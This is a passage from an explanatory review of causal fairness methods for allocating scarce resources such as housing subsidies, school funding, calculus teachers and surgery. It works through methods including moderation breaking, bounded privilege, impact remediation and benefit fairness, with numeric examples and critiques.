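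*Do time-limited subsidy programs reduce homelessness for single adults?* (Blackwell and Santillano, 2023) comes closer to measuring unequal gains. It studies a different programme in Los Angeles, which pays part of the rent for up to two years. The study compares 3,677 participants with 29,843 people who entered the system at the same time but were offered no such subsidy, weighting the comparison group to match the participants on dozens of characteristics. Of the participants, 62.5% of Black people and 63.8% of Latinx people moved into a subsidised home. Over four years, enrolment reduced the use of homeless services by 19.1% for Black participants and 30.6% for Latinx participants.

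The groups received nearly equal shares but benefited unequally, as in the equal-shares row of the housing table. The evidence is limited because nobody assigned people to the programme at random, and caseworkers may have picked people who were already doing better. The reductions are also percentages of each group's own rate of service use, so the difference between groups could be smaller in percentage points, which are the better scale for deciding how to allocate scarce places.

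Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, used the city's data to design an allocation rule and measure how much, if at all, making it fair worsens overall outcomes. The rule estimates a person's outcome in each kind of housing, subtracts a penalty for that housing's scarcity, and puts the person in the queue for the kind with the highest result. Fairness constraints change the penalties for some groups. They trained the rule on people assessed from January 2015 to the end of 2017 and tested it on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. A success meant no return to homeless services within two years.

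| Rule | Share of successes |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| What the city actually did | 59.46% |
| Maximise successes | 62.53% |
| Maximise, with priority for minority groups in allocation | 62.51% |
| Maximise, with priority for minority groups in outcomes | 62.53% |

Requiring fairness in allocation lowered the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. One reason is that the constraints were mild. They required minority groups to do at least as well as white people, not equally well, and the unconstrained rule already met the constraint on outcomes. The most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most from housing, so maximising successes did not exclude them. The test used outcomes estimated by statistical models, because nobody can observe how a person would have fared with different housing.

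This result can be consistent with California Policy Lab's because Tang and colleagues count everyone who was assessed, and there was housing for only about 23% of them. A group can do worse in supportive housing and still have a good average success rate overall.

### Equal targeting with unequal results

Businesses face the same problem when they decide who gets a discount. In *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, Idan and Li (2025) imagine that Amazon offers a Whole Foods coupon to equal proportions of its new Black subscribers and other new subscribers. Black neighbourhoods lack premium grocery stores, so the coupon is worth less there and fewer Black customers sign up. Idan and Li call such differences in how groups respond "decisional disparities". They argue that a firm should take responsibility for them, even though customers make the decisions, because otherwise it could pick offers that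 only some groups want and still appear neutral.

They define a fair targeting policy as one under which both groups have the same rate of positive outcomes:

P(Y = 1 | W, S = 0) = P(Y = 1 | W, S = 1)

Here W is the policy's assignment of treatments. The method trains a neural network to predict each customer's outcome with and without the offer, and the firm uses the difference to choose whom to target. Training minimises the network's prediction errors plus a penalty, weighted by δ, for any distance between the two groups' distributions of outcomes. If δ is too large, the network predicts outcomes badly and so can't balance them either.

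Idan and Li tested the network on two datasets. In the first, from a door-to-door canvassing experiment, success means positive feelings towards transgender people and the protected attribute is age group. In the second, from a marketing campaign, success means choosing a particular brand and the protected attribute is sex. They estimated what each policy would have achieved by reweighting people in a test sample, a standard way to evaluate a policy that nobody has used.

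| Method | Canvassing: success | Canvassing: imbalance | Marketing: success | Marketing: imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal regression | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Causal forest | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Network without the penalty | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Network with the penalty | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The penalty removed more than three quarters of the imbalance with almost no loss of success. These results are encouraging, but they are reported without margins of error, and the imbalance measure does not match the definition of fairness because it compares the groups' shares among people who had a positive outcome. If 40% of customers were women and both sexes responded at the same rate, the policy would be fair under that definition but would have an imbalance of 0.2.

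These results also don't test the coupon story, because none of the four methods gives the groups equal shares. The closest test is a set of simulated campaigns with 5,000 to 50,000 customers, in which the firm chooses whom to target over several rounds. Targeting customers at random, which gives each group its proportionate share on average, produced fewer successes and more imbalance than a version of the method built for repeated decisions. Random targeting can leave an imbalance because the groups respond differently to the offer or because they would have behaved differently without it, and the simulations don't separate the two causes.

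The penalty pushes the groups' success rates together whether the difference comes from the baseline, unequal shares or unequal gains, so a firm using it could end up compensating for a baseline gap that its offers did not create. Limiting only the part that comes from unequal gains requires a constraint on the interaction between group and resource.

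## Can a rule be designed to switch the interaction off?

Gultchin and colleagues propose a constraint they call "moderation breaking". They look for the allocation rule with the best average outcome among those under which the interaction adds about as much to one group's average as to the other's. In an earlier abstract, Gultchin and colleagues describe the aim as finding the best a decision-maker can do with the available actions, without imagining people in other groups or planning for an idealised "fair world".

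Without some constraint, a better average often comes with a wider gap between groups. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes tests in which a new policy was trained on records of an old one. On income data, a random policy gave the two sexes average rewards of 0.498 and 0.501. Training aimed only at a higher average raised these to 0.902 and 0.737, widening the gap from 0.003 to 0.165. The gap also widened in the other four comparisons that started from a random policy.

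### What the constraint limits

Gultchin and colleagues divide a person's expected outcome into f(s, x), which no rule can change, h(a, x), which depends on the resource but not on the group, and g(a, s, x), which depends on both. A rule σ gives different amounts to different people, so they average g over the people in each group, using the amounts those people receive under σ. If G_σ(s) stands for this average in group s, the problem is:

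maximise the average of Y under σ, subject to (G_σ(w) − G_σ(b))² ≤ ε

The designer chooses the slack, ε, which limits the square of the difference. A slack of 625 allows a difference of up to 25, and allowing twice that difference requires four times the slack.

Take the housing example again, with the previous section's equal groups and budget for half of all residents, and suppose g includes the whole gain from the subsidy. With zero slack, the best rule equalises average gains by subsidising 40% of w and 60% of b. With a slack of 625, it subsidises half of each group. Once the slack reaches 22,500, the square of 150, the constraint no longer matters and every subsidy goes to w.

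The name "moderation breaking" is slightly overstated. No allocation rule can change g itself, since employers who discriminate will still discriminate. The constraint only changes who gets how much, so that g contributes equally to the two averages. It can also hold by coincidence, if g helps some members of w and hurts others by the same total amount.

The constraint does not limit h. In the version of the housing example where only family background matters, an analyst who records family background can put the whole gain into h. Then g is zero, so every rule satisfies the constraint. If the city has money for 45% of residents, the rule with the largest total gain subsidises all the better-off families and nobody else. These families gain 180 each and make up 70% of w but only 20% of b, so w gains 126 on average and b gains 36. The gap grows from 20 to 110 even though the rule satisfies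 the constraint.

A designer can predict what a new rule would do from records of the old one, under the usual assumption that only chance decided how much people in the same group with the same characteristics received. The new rule must also change only the amounts. For instance, people must not alter their characteristics to qualify, and a given amount must do as much good as it did before. These conditions are demanding, but none concerns what a person would have earned in another group, so a designer can use the method without treating race as a cause.

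### Training the rule

Gultchin's doctoral thesis, *Causal and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), describes the method's two phases in detail. In the first phase, a neural network learns to predict outcomes from the existing records. It has separate components for f, g and h and adds up their outputs. Training adjusts all three at once to reduce the squared error between predicted and recorded outcomes.

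In the second phase, the designer freezes this network and trains a second one as the allocation rule. The rule takes a person's group and characteristics and returns an amount of the resource. The frozen network predicts the outcome for that amount, and training adjusts the rule to raise the average prediction. The frozen g component also supplies the two group averages that the constraint compares.

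To enforce the constraint, the training subtracts a penalty when the squared difference exceeds the slack, ε. The size of the penalty depends on a multiplier, λ. Each step adds to λ the amount by which the squared difference exceeds ε, multiplied by μ, a number that increases during training. If the squared difference is below ε, the same formula lowers λ, but never below zero. The penalty therefore grows while a rule keeps violating the constraint and is zero for a rule that satisfies it comfortably.

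A rule trained in this way could assign amounts that nobody has ever received, where the predictions are guesswork. Gultchin therefore limits the rule's output for each combination of group and characteristics, a step called action clipping. The allowed interval runs from the smallest to the largest amount observed for such people, extended in both directions by η times the distance between them. With η = 0, the rule stays within the observed range. The experiments use η = 1, so if similar children had spent between 200 and 300 days in a programme, the rule could assign anything from 100 to 400, and two-thirds of that interval has no data for such children. Gultchin chose η = 1 to allow some extrapolation and a higher average outcome, but the gains reported outside the observed range depend on how well the network extrapolates.

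### The linear programme and its weights

If all the variables fall into a limited number of categories, the second phase doesn't need a neural network. The problem becomes a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves it exactly. For a yes-or-no resource, let q(s, x) be the probability that the rule gives it to a person in group s with characteristics x, and let d(s, x) be that person's expected gain. The programme chooses the probabilities q to maximise

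Σ p(s, x) · d(s, x) · q(s, x)

where the sum runs over both groups and all characteristics, and p(s, x) is the fraction of the whole population that has group s and characteristics x. The constraint is that the part of this sum that comes from w and the part that comes from b differ by at most √ε.

The printed programme weights gains by p(s, x), which is right for the objective but wrong for the constraint. The main formula compares averages within each group, so the constraint needs the weight p(x | s), the fraction of group s that has characteristics x. Since p(s, x) equals p(x | s) multiplied by the group's share of the population, the printed constraint instead compares the groups' contributions to the overall average.

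The mistake does little harm when the groups are equal in size. It halves both averages, so a slack of zero means the same as before, and a positive slack allows twice the intended difference. The printed programme can give a very different answer when the group sizes differ. Suppose w makes up 80% of the city and b 20%, and the city can still subsidise half of its residents.

| Weights in the constraint | Share of w / b | Average gain in w / b | Gap | Share of residents subsidised |
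|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x \| s), as in the main formula | 45% / 68% | 68 / 68 | 20 | 50% |
| p(s, x), as printed | 17% / 100% | 25 / 100 | −55 | 33% |

The printed version subsidises all of b and one sixth of w, which leaves b 55 ahead and a third of the subsidies unused. If w were the 20% minority instead of b, it would subsidise all of w and 37.5% of b, and the gap would grow to 132.5, so a constraint meant to stop the rule from favouring w would make it favour w heavily.

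Gultchin repeats the programme with the same weights. The paper appeared in 2024 in the proceedings of the Third Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning. The programme's constraint should use p(x | s), and its objective needs no change. The mistake should not affect the experiments, which train neural networks on the main formula.

### Five splits, five allocations

The linear programme also implicitly treats the whole gain, d, as g, because its constraint uses d. The neural network instead learns its own split between f, g and h, and many different splits fit the data equally well. The constraint applies only to g, so the choice of split determines the rule.

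The table applies the constraint with zero slack to the five ways of writing the housing example, again with equal groups and subsidies for at most half of all residents. For example, if h holds the gain in b, g adds 50 for each subsidised member of w and nothing for anyone in b, so the two groups' averages of g are equal only if nobody in w gets a subsidy.

| What h holds | Share of w / b | Average in w / b | Gap | Average of everyone |
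|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and g holds the whole gain | 40% / 60% | 360 / 340 | 20 | 350 |
| The gain in b | 0% / 100% | 300 / 380 | −80 | 340 |
| The gain in w | 100% / 0% | 450 / 280 | 170 | 365 |
| The mean of the two gains | 0% / 0% | 300 / 280 | 20 | 290 |
| Nothing, and g holds everything | 32% / 68% | 348 / 348 | 0 | 348 |

If h is the gain in w, the constraint bans subsidies for b, because each one adds −50 to the average of g in b. The result is the same as with no constraint. If h is the mean gain, each subsidy adds 25 to the average of g in w or subtracts 25 from it in b, so the averages are equal only if the city gives out no subsidies.

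The problem gets worse if h can include any common gain k. When k is 250, g is −100 for a subsidised member of w and −150 for a subsidised member of b. The original rule subsidises 60% of w and 40% of b, so g averages −60 in both groups. This rule widened the gap from 20 to 70, yet it satisfies the constraint exactly and is the best rule that does. Apart from exactly equal shares, every way of dividing the full budget between w and b is the best rule for some value of k. Training a network only to predict outcomes does not rule out the odd description in which the subsidy adds 250 for everyone and group membership then takes away 100 or 150.

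Gultchin acknowledges that g might absorb f and h. This would lead to the rule in the bottom row, which equalises average incomes. But the middle rows show that h absorbing too much of the gain is just as serious, and the extra regularisation that Gultchin suggests would not necessarily help. For example, a penalty that keeps g small would favour the mean gain in this example, which leads to no subsidies.

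A designer therefore has to choose the split and justify it before imposing the constraint. If the aim is to keep the programme from widening the gap that exists without it, g should hold the whole gain, which is the predicted outcome with amount a minus the predicted outcome with none. Any good model of the outcome can be used to calculate this, so no special network is needed. If everyone in the data received something, as with school funding, the designer can use a reference amount such as the current level instead of zero, and say so. If the aim is to close the whole gap, g should hold everything, and the constraint then makes the rule compensate for the baseline gap too.

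A rule that equalises outcomes may not exist, although treating nobody always satisfies the constraint when g holds only the gain. If members of w earned 400 without the subsidy instead of 300, they would stay ahead of b even if the city subsidised everyone in b and nobody in w. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) sets out conditions under which such a rule exists. Roughly, the effect of group membership on the outcome has to be small compared with the effect of the treatment. Equalising both treatment and outcomes is harder. It is possible if one group is ahead under one treatment and the other group under the other, which isn't so in the housing example. Where no such rule exists, the paper's method searches for one that is as fair as possible on both counts.

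Kim and colleagues, who studied scrubbers for power plants, limit the absolute difference between the two groups' average welfare under the rule. They can calculate this difference without splitting welfare into parts.

### Schools and premature babies

Gultchin and colleagues tested the moderation-breaking constraint on two datasets. The first covers 345 New York City schools, which they classified by whether most students are white. It records whether each school offers advanced courses, whether it offers calculus, and how many full-time counsellors it has. The resource is funding, and the outcome represents the percentage of students who take college entrance exams.

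The experiment uses real schools, but the researchers simulated the funding with a formula based on each school's characteristics and majority race, plus random noise. They generated new outcomes by multiplying the recorded exam figure by 20 and adding terms for funding, race, the characteristics and their products. They drew the weights at random, with higher averages for terms that involve funding so that funding would have a noticeable effect. Because the researchers built the interaction into the data, the experiment can test whether the method limits a known kind of interaction, but it provides no evidence about how funding affects actual schools.

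The second dataset comes from the programme for premature babies. The resource is days of attendance, and the outcome is test scores at age three. Families chose how many days to attend, but the researchers treat the days as if an official had assigned them. If the parents who kept attending also read to their children more, the estimated effect of the extra days would include some of the effect of the reading. The researchers adjust for 31 recorded characteristics, which may or may not capture such differences.

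They enlarged both datasets to 20,000 cases by drawing from the original records with replacement. For the babies, they drew each child's group and characteristics this way, then predicted the days and the test score with two models trained on the original data. Resampling gives a neural network more cases to train on but no new information. Only about 24 of the original 345 schools (7%) are white-majority, so everything the network learns about that group comes from those 24.

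As the slack tightened, the difference in average g and the average outcome both fell in each dataset. Most of the drop in outcomes was in the white group. The rule moved more white-majority schools and more children of white mothers to lower amounts, while giving the other group as many high amounts as the clipping allowed. The average outcome still stayed above the existing policy's in both experiments.

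The tightest settings did not always remove the interaction. For the schools, Gultchin shows the recommended funding at a slack of 17, which still allows the averages of g to differ by about 4 points. The smallest slacks in the plots match the smallest violation that training could reach, so clipping may have kept the rule from going further. For the babies, the corresponding slack is 0.01, which allows a difference of only 0.1 points.

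The resource taken from the white group did not go to anyone else, because the only budgets in the experiments are separate clipping intervals for each combination of group and characteristics. In the housing example, the two groups share a fixed number of subsidies, so a subsidy that w gives up goes to someone in b. Without that shared limit, and with the whole gain in g, the constraint would lead the city to subsidise everyone in b and two thirds of w, and to deny the other third subsidies that nobody else wanted. This levelling down is a serious objection to the constraint when the resource is plentiful.

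Leaving group membership out of the rule made no difference to the average outcome or to the violation in either dataset, so hiding race from the rule did not limit the interaction in these data. The researchers did not compare the method with earlier fairness methods because they considered the objectives too different for a meaningful comparison. They also did not report what happens if the network learns a different split, for example when retrained from another random starting point. The housing example suggests that this would be the most useful check.

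### Equal benefit from a change of rule

Gultchin and colleagues propose a second constraint for decision-makers who don't want to add to an existing gap but either cannot reduce it or consider it legitimate. In one of their examples, a committee redesigning a high-school exam can't change how much schools differ in what they offer, but it can make the exam clearer without favouring students from some schools over others. Similarly, if manufacturers have adjusted a medical device for biological differences between the sexes, an update should improve the readings for men and women alike.

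The equal benefit constraint compares each person's outcome under the new rule, Y_new, with the same person's outcome under the old one, Y_old. The whole distribution of the change must be the same in both groups:

P(Y_new − Y_old ≤ z | S = w) = P(Y_new − Y_old ≤ z | S = b), for every z

The constraint requires that, for any amount z, the same fraction of each group ends up better off by more than z. This is stricter than requiring the same average improvement. A rule that improves outcomes by 10 for everyone in w, by 20 for half of b, and by nothing for the other half of b raises both averages by 10 but violates the constraint.

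The constraint preserves whatever gap the old rule produced. Suppose the city already subsidises 60% of w and 40% of b, so that the gap is 70, and then finds money to subsidise another tenth of all residents. Raising the shares to 68% and 52% improves each group's average by 12, so the gap stays at 70, even though 50 of it came from the old rule. If everyone in a group gains the same amount from a subsidy, even these shares violate the full constraint, because 8% of w would gain 150 each and 12% of b would gain 100 each. The city could then hand out the new money only if the constraint allowed some slack.

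### Why nobody can see the distribution of gains

The average improvement can be estimated from data, given the usual assumptions, but the distribution of individual improvements cannot. Suppose that half of a group earns 300 and half earns 400 under both the old rule and the new one. Perhaps nobody's income would change, or perhaps everyone who earns 300 under one rule would earn 400 under the other, so that half the group gains 100 and half loses 100. Each person lives under only one of the rules, so the records would look the same in both cases. They therefore can't be used to estimate the joint distribution, which describes how the same person's two outcomes go together.

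Gultchin and colleagues deal with this by calculating the limits within which the distribution must lie. They assume that, among people with the same group and characteristics, Y_new and Y_old follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions) with the same variance V for both outcomes. If the expected improvement for these people is m and the correlation between the two outcomes is ρ, then:

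P(Y_new − Y_old ≤ z) = Φ((z − m) / √(2V(1 − ρ)))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The data can determine m and V but not ρ, which could be anything from −1 to 1. The probability is largest at one of these extremes and smallest at the other, so setting ρ to −1 and then to 1 gives its tightest limits.

For example, suppose a new housing rule raises expected income by 50 and incomes have a standard deviation of 100, so V is 10,000. The fraction of people who would lose from the change depends on ρ. If ρ is close to 1, everyone gains almost exactly 50 and nobody loses. If ρ is −1, the fraction is Φ(−50/200), or 40%. The data are consistent with both answers and with everything in between.

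To apply the constraint, the designer averages the lower and upper limits over the people in each group at each value of z on a grid. Training then makes the two groups' average lower limits match, and likewise their average upper limits, allowing some slack in the sum of the squared differences. The aim is to leave no evidence that the distributions differ.

Two groups can have the same limits but different distributions. For example, the limits on the fraction of people who lose could be 0% and 40% for both groups, while in reality nobody in w loses and 40% of b do. No method could rule this out from such data without further assumptions, so a city should not tell residents that the rule benefits both groups equally.

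The normal distribution also simplifies the constraint. V is the same for everyone, so the limits depend only on how the expected improvements m are distributed within each group. The limits match at every z exactly when the two groups have the same distribution of m, which can be estimated from the data. The unidentifiable part does not affect the comparison because the assumptions treat it identically in both groups.

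The researchers prove that the error in the formula is no larger than the distance between the true joint distribution and the normal one, but nobody can measure that distance without knowing the true joint distribution. An alternative is Fréchet bounds, which limit how often two events can occur together given how often each occurs separately. They don't assume a normal distribution, but they take more computation and can be very wide. If each event has a probability of 0.5, the bounds only narrow the probability of both occurring to between 0% and 50%. Gultchin also suggests adapting a method for bounding individual effects that Lei and Candès published in 2021.

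### The equal benefit experiment

The researchers tested this constraint only on the New York schools, because the data on premature babies did not suit its assumptions. The first phase trains one network to predict outcomes and another to predict how much funding the existing rule gives. The second phase trains the new rule, estimating its average outcome by reweighting the records. A school's recorded outcome counts for more if the new rule would be more likely than the old one to give it the funding it received. This method, inverse probability weighting, keeps the new rule close to amounts that schools have received.

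Tightening the slack reduced the difference between the groups' limits and barely changed either group's average outcome. The recommended funding also looked similar with and without the constraint, so equal benefit seems to have involved little trade-off here. In the moderation-breaking results, by contrast, the white-majority schools lost funding. One reason is that the equal benefit constraint does not address existing disparities, so it is a weaker requirement.

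Because the outcomes are simulated, the researchers could check the method against the formula that generated them, which nobody could do with real schools. The estimates for white-majority schools are still hard to trust. Gultchin describes their average outcome as unusually high and plots it on a scale that runs to 225, compared with 30 for the other schools. Gultchin says this is probably because reweighting works badly with so few white-majority schools. When a rule gives a few schools very large weights, a handful of records can make it appear to do well. The claim that neither group lost anything depends on the estimates for white-majority schools.

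Leaving race out of the rule slightly increased the violation and lowered the average outcome. The existing rule had the smallest violation because keeping it changes nobody's outcome.

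## Which other rules have been proposed when effects differ?

Moderation breaking compares group averages, so a rule can satisfy it even if some people gain a great deal from belonging to their group. Kusner and colleagues instead propose bounded privilege, a constraint that limits how much each person can gain this way.

### A limit on each person's privilege

A person's privilege is the difference between the outcome they can expect and the outcome the same person could expect as a member of another group. Let z be the full list of who receives the resource, s the person's own group and s′ any other group. The limit is:

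E[Y(z, s)] − E[Y(z, s′)] < τ

Both averages are for people with this person's recorded characteristics. The list z is the same on both sides, so only the group differs. The list covers everybody because one person's subsidy may affect a neighbour's income. The decision-maker then looks for the list that gives the largest total while staying within the budget and keeping everyone's privilege below τ.

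Suppose group membership causes both the baseline gap of 20 in the housing example and the unequal gains. Without a subsidy, a member of w earns 300 instead of the 280 they would earn as a member of b, a privilege of 20. With a subsidy, they earn 450 instead of 380, a privilege of 70. If τ is 20 or less, no list satisfies the limit, even if nobody gets a subsidy. If τ is above 20 and at most 70, nobody in w can have a subsidy, and a city with money for half of its residents subsidises everyone in b. If τ is above 70, every subsidy goes to w. Raising τ from 70 to slightly above 70 therefore moves the gap from 80 in favour of b to 170 in favour of w.

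Real populations would usually change more smoothly, because privilege varies from person to person. A designer could also allocate subsidies by lottery and apply the limit to each person's expected privilege before the draw. A member of w with a chance p of a subsidy has an expected privilege of 20 + 50p, so a τ of 45 would let the city subsidise just under half of w. Kusner and colleagues' method instead gives each person a definite yes or no.

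The limit is one-sided, so members of b, who have negative privilege, never violate it. Kusner and colleagues decided against limiting the absolute difference because that would limit how much help could go to people who would have done better in another group, the people they want to help.

The formula is hard to calculate if group membership also influences the recorded characteristics. A member of w who had grown up in b might have had fewer qualifications, and predicting how many requires an equation for qualifications as well as one for income. Kusner and colleagues avoid the extra equation by using two models. One predicts the total from all the characteristics, and the other calculates privilege without the characteristics that group membership influences. That leaves only the outcome equation, which researchers could in principle estimate by experiment.

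### When there is no interaction

Kusner and colleagues note in the preprint that no allocation can reduce anyone's privilege if the resource helps everybody equally. They attribute this to the resource, not the rule.

Unequal shares can still close the gap between group averages. If the subsidy adds 100 in both groups and the city gives it to 40% of w and 60% of b, both groups average 340. Every member of w still earns 20 more than they would have earned in b, but the extra subsidies for b offset that difference on average.

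The published version's example of two neighbours and one subsidy mixes up these two gaps. The majority neighbour earns 100,000 dollars a year with the subsidy and 60,000 without it, while the minority neighbour earns 50,000 with it and 10,000 without it. Because the two are otherwise alike, Kusner and colleagues treat each neighbour's income as what the other would have earned as a member of the other group. With τ set to zero, they calculate a privilege of 90,000 for the majority neighbour if that neighbour gets the subsidy, which breaks the limit, and a privilege of −10,000 if the minority neighbour gets it, which satisfies the limit.

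Both calculations compare a neighbour who has the subsidy with one who doesn't, whereas the formula changes only the group. Under the formula, the majority neighbour's privilege is 100,000 − 50,000 = 50,000 with the subsidy and 60,000 − 10,000 = 50,000 without it. Neither allocation meets a limit of zero, and neither reduces the privilege, because the subsidy has the same effect on income in both groups. Giving the subsidy to the minority neighbour instead of the majority neighbour does reduce the gap between their actual incomes, from 90,000 to 10,000.

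### Calculus teachers in New York

Kusner and colleagues tested bounded privilege on 345 public high schools in New York City. They imagined that the federal government could pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of them, and wanted to raise the share of students who take college entrance exams. Students can often take classes at nearby schools, so the researchers let a calculus course affect the five nearest schools too, with a smaller effect at longer distances. They assumed that no school taught calculus to begin with.

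The paper's preprint classifies each school as Black, Hispanic or white according to the majority of its students. The published version instead uses the proportion of students from each group, and compares every school with hypothetical versions of itself in which all the students belong to one group.

| Limit on privilege | 2018 preprint | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | τ = 0.046: teachers go to majority-Hispanic and majority-Black schools | τ = 0.034: teachers go to majority-Hispanic and majority-Black schools |
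| Looser | τ = 0.084: more white schools, fewer Black schools, about as many Hispanic schools | τ = 0.097: more white schools, fewer Hispanic schools, about as many Black schools |
| None | All 25 go to majority-white schools | 23 of 25 go to majority-white schools |

Without a limit, almost every teacher goes to a white school in both versions. The versions differ in whose schools lose teachers as the limit loosens, so that result depends on how the researchers represented race. The estimates come from comparing existing schools with and without calculus, and these schools may also differ in other ways that affect how many students take the exams.

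The main objection to bounded privilege is that it depends on the outcome a person or school would have had in another group. Gultchin and colleagues cite this as a crucial difference from their own work. Kusner and colleagues' two-model approach reduces the number of equations a designer must know, but it does not answer the objection that the comparison is meaningless for race.

### Minimising the measured gap

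Bynum and colleagues avoid that objection by treating groups only as a way of dividing people up. Their method, impact remediation, estimates the resource's effect on the outcome in each group and searches for the allocation within the budget that minimizes a measured gap.

A resource may reach members of both groups at once, as a teacher reaches everyone at a school. In Bynum and colleagues' example, an employer wants applications from two universities to be more balanced by gender and can afford a booth at one career fair. About 8% of students in one gender group apply, compared with 16% in the other. A booth at the first university would raise applications but leave the gap at about 8 percentage points. A booth at the second would cut the gap to 6 points, so the employer puts it there.

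The designer can choose to minimise the gap across the whole population, the gaps within each school, or the amount by which any group falls short of some minimum rate. They can also add constraints, such as bounded privilege for any attribute they are willing to treat as a cause, or a "do no harm" constraint that prevents the allocation from lowering any group's average.

A weakness of the method is that it can rate a poorer allocation as highly as a richer one, as the housing example shows. If the city subsidises 32% of w and 68% of b, both groups average 348. If it subsidises 20% of b and nobody else, both average 300. The gap is zero in both cases, so the objective does not favour either one. The "do no harm" constraint doesn't rule out the second allocation, since it leaves nobody worse off than without the programme. A designer who wants the first has to add a further step, such as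 choosing the largest total among the allocations with the smallest gap.

### How the two rules chose schools

Bynum and colleagues compared impact remediation with bounded privilege on new data about 490 New York schools in 2017–18, with money for 100 calculus teachers. They divided students into the seven racial and ethnic categories used in federal data. About 25% of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students took entrance exams, compared with about 40% of Asian students. They measured the disparity by adding up the differences in exam-taking between every pair of groups.

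They kept much of the earlier model, including the effects on nearby schools, but estimated a separate equation for each group and accounted for which schools already taught calculus. The table gives the percentage change in each group's exam-taking rate. The bounded privilege column uses the smallest τ that any allocation could satisfy, 0.567.

| | Impact remediation | Impact remediation with "do no harm" | Bounded privilege | Largest total, no constraint |
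|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.76 | +1.78 | +1.20 | +1.21 |
| Hispanic | +0.24 | +0.54 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| White | +0.42 | +0.74 | +1.46 | +1.48 |
| Asian | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| Pacific Islander | +0.16 | +1.02 | +1.61 | +1.64 |
| American Indian | +5.26 | +5.56 | +3.50 | +3.51 |
| Two or more races | −1.35 | 0.00 | +0.43 | +0.47 |
| All students | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.95 | +0.97 |
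| Disparity (1.429 with no new teachers) | 1.386 | 1.394 | 1.435 | 1.435 |

Bounded privilege left the disparity slightly larger than it would have been without any new teachers, and its outcome was almost the same as with no constraint. One reason is that a τ of 0.567 is very loose. It allows a school's exam-taking rate to be more than 50 percentage points higher than it would be with a different racial mix. No allocation could meet a tighter limit, probably because most of that advantage exists before any teacher arrives. Kusner and colleagues could fairly reply that their rule is designed to raise the total without rewarding privilege, and that it doesn't guarantee anything about the gap.

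Impact remediation reduced the disparity by only 3%, partly by lowering exam-taking among students of two or more races. A calculus teacher presumably does not stop students from taking exams, but the fitted equations allow negative effects, and Bynum and colleagues say that judging whether this one is real would require a full analysis of the model. With the "do no harm" constraint, all seven groups did better than without it, though the disparity was slightly larger. This is a strong argument for always including the constraint, because an allocation chosen only to minimize the gap will leave every group worse off if that makes the gap even slightly smaller.

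The measure also gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. Hispanic students were among those least likely to take the exams, but they gained less from impact remediation than from the other two rules. The method also picked a noticeably different set of schools, with a larger fraction of female students, when Bynum and colleagues split the seven categories by gender to make 14 groups. They think the designer should choose the groups in context, which is reasonable, but it means that two designers with the same data and aim could fund different schools.

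### Equal treatment at equal expected benefit

A hospital with too few operating theatres usually wants to know who will gain most from surgery, and a rule that only tries to close a gap may ignore this. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, start from the gain. Their basic requirement, benefit fairness, is that people with the same expected benefit have the same chance of the resource, whatever their group. If Δ is the expected benefit, then for every value δ:

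P(A = 1 | Δ = δ, S = w) = P(A = 1 | Δ = δ, S = b)

To achieve benefit fairness, the decision-maker estimates everyone's expected benefit from their recorded characteristics, including their group, and gives the resource to the people with the largest expected benefits until the budget runs out. If several people tie for the last places, a lottery gives them all the same chance. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that no other rule with the same budget has a higher average outcome, so benefit fairness does not reduce the total benefit.

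In their example, a team of cancer surgeons has equal numbers of male and female patients and can operate on half of all its patients. The outcome is two-year survival. A biopsy gives each patient a severity between 0 and 1. Surgery raises the chance of survival by a third of the severity for both men and women, so a patient with a severity of 0.6 gains 20 percentage points. The average severity is two thirds for men and one third for women.

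The team operates on everyone with a severity above 0.5, which is 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Women are therefore 50 percentage points less likely to have surgery, although the team treats equally ill men and women identically. In Plečko and Bareinboim's decomposition, the whole difference comes from the indirect path from sex through severity, and the direct and spurious parts are zero.

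The table adds the survival rates that follow from the equations in their example, and includes two further rules that they propose.

| Rule | Men / women who have surgery | Men / women who survive | All who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 0% / 0% | 36.7% / 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Benefit fairness | 75% / 25% | 56.1% / 48.9% | 52.5% |
| Shares at most 20 points apart | 60% / 40% | 53.3% / 51.0% | 52.2% |
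| Adjusted benefit | 50% / 50% | 51.0% / 52.1% | 51.6% |

Without surgery, women are more likely to survive than men, but under benefit fairness women's survival rate is about 7 percentage points lower than men's. Both sexes are better off than with no surgery, and no other use of the same operating theatres would save more patients.

### Adjusting the benefit

Expected benefits can result from unfair treatment, as in the housing example. A rule based only on benefits then carries that discrimination into the allocation. Plečko and Bareinboim describe benefit fairness as a minimal requirement and offer a stronger version, causal benefit fairness. The decision-maker decides which causal paths from group membership to benefit are unfair, calculates what each person's benefit would be without those paths, and applies benefit fairness to the adjusted figures.

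In their example, the surgeons learn that women are less severely ill because they attend regular screening, which finds their cancers earlier. To remove this effect, the surgeons assume that women would keep the same order of severity if doctors diagnosed them as late as men. A woman with a severity of 0.5 is more ill than 75% of women. The man who is more ill than 75% of men has a severity of 0.87, so her adjusted benefit is 29 percentage points instead of 17. The data cannot confirm that the order would stay the same, because nobody observes the same woman with both an early and a late diagnosis.

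With adjusted benefits, the team operates on equal shares of men and women. Plečko and Bareinboim set the cut-off at an adjusted benefit of one quarter, but this would fill only 44% of the places in a 50% budget. A cut-off of about 0.236 fills them all. The team then operates on men with a severity above 0.71 and women with a severity above 0.29, and about 9 fewer patients per 1,000 survive than under benefit fairness.

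The adjustment seems misplaced here. Women gain less from surgery because screening has already helped them, and the adjusted rule gives surgery to women who would gain as little as 10 percentage points while turning away men who would gain up to 24. The adjustment makes more sense for the housing subsidy, where the lower gain is due to discrimination. Under this method, the decision-maker has to judge whether the adjustment is appropriate.

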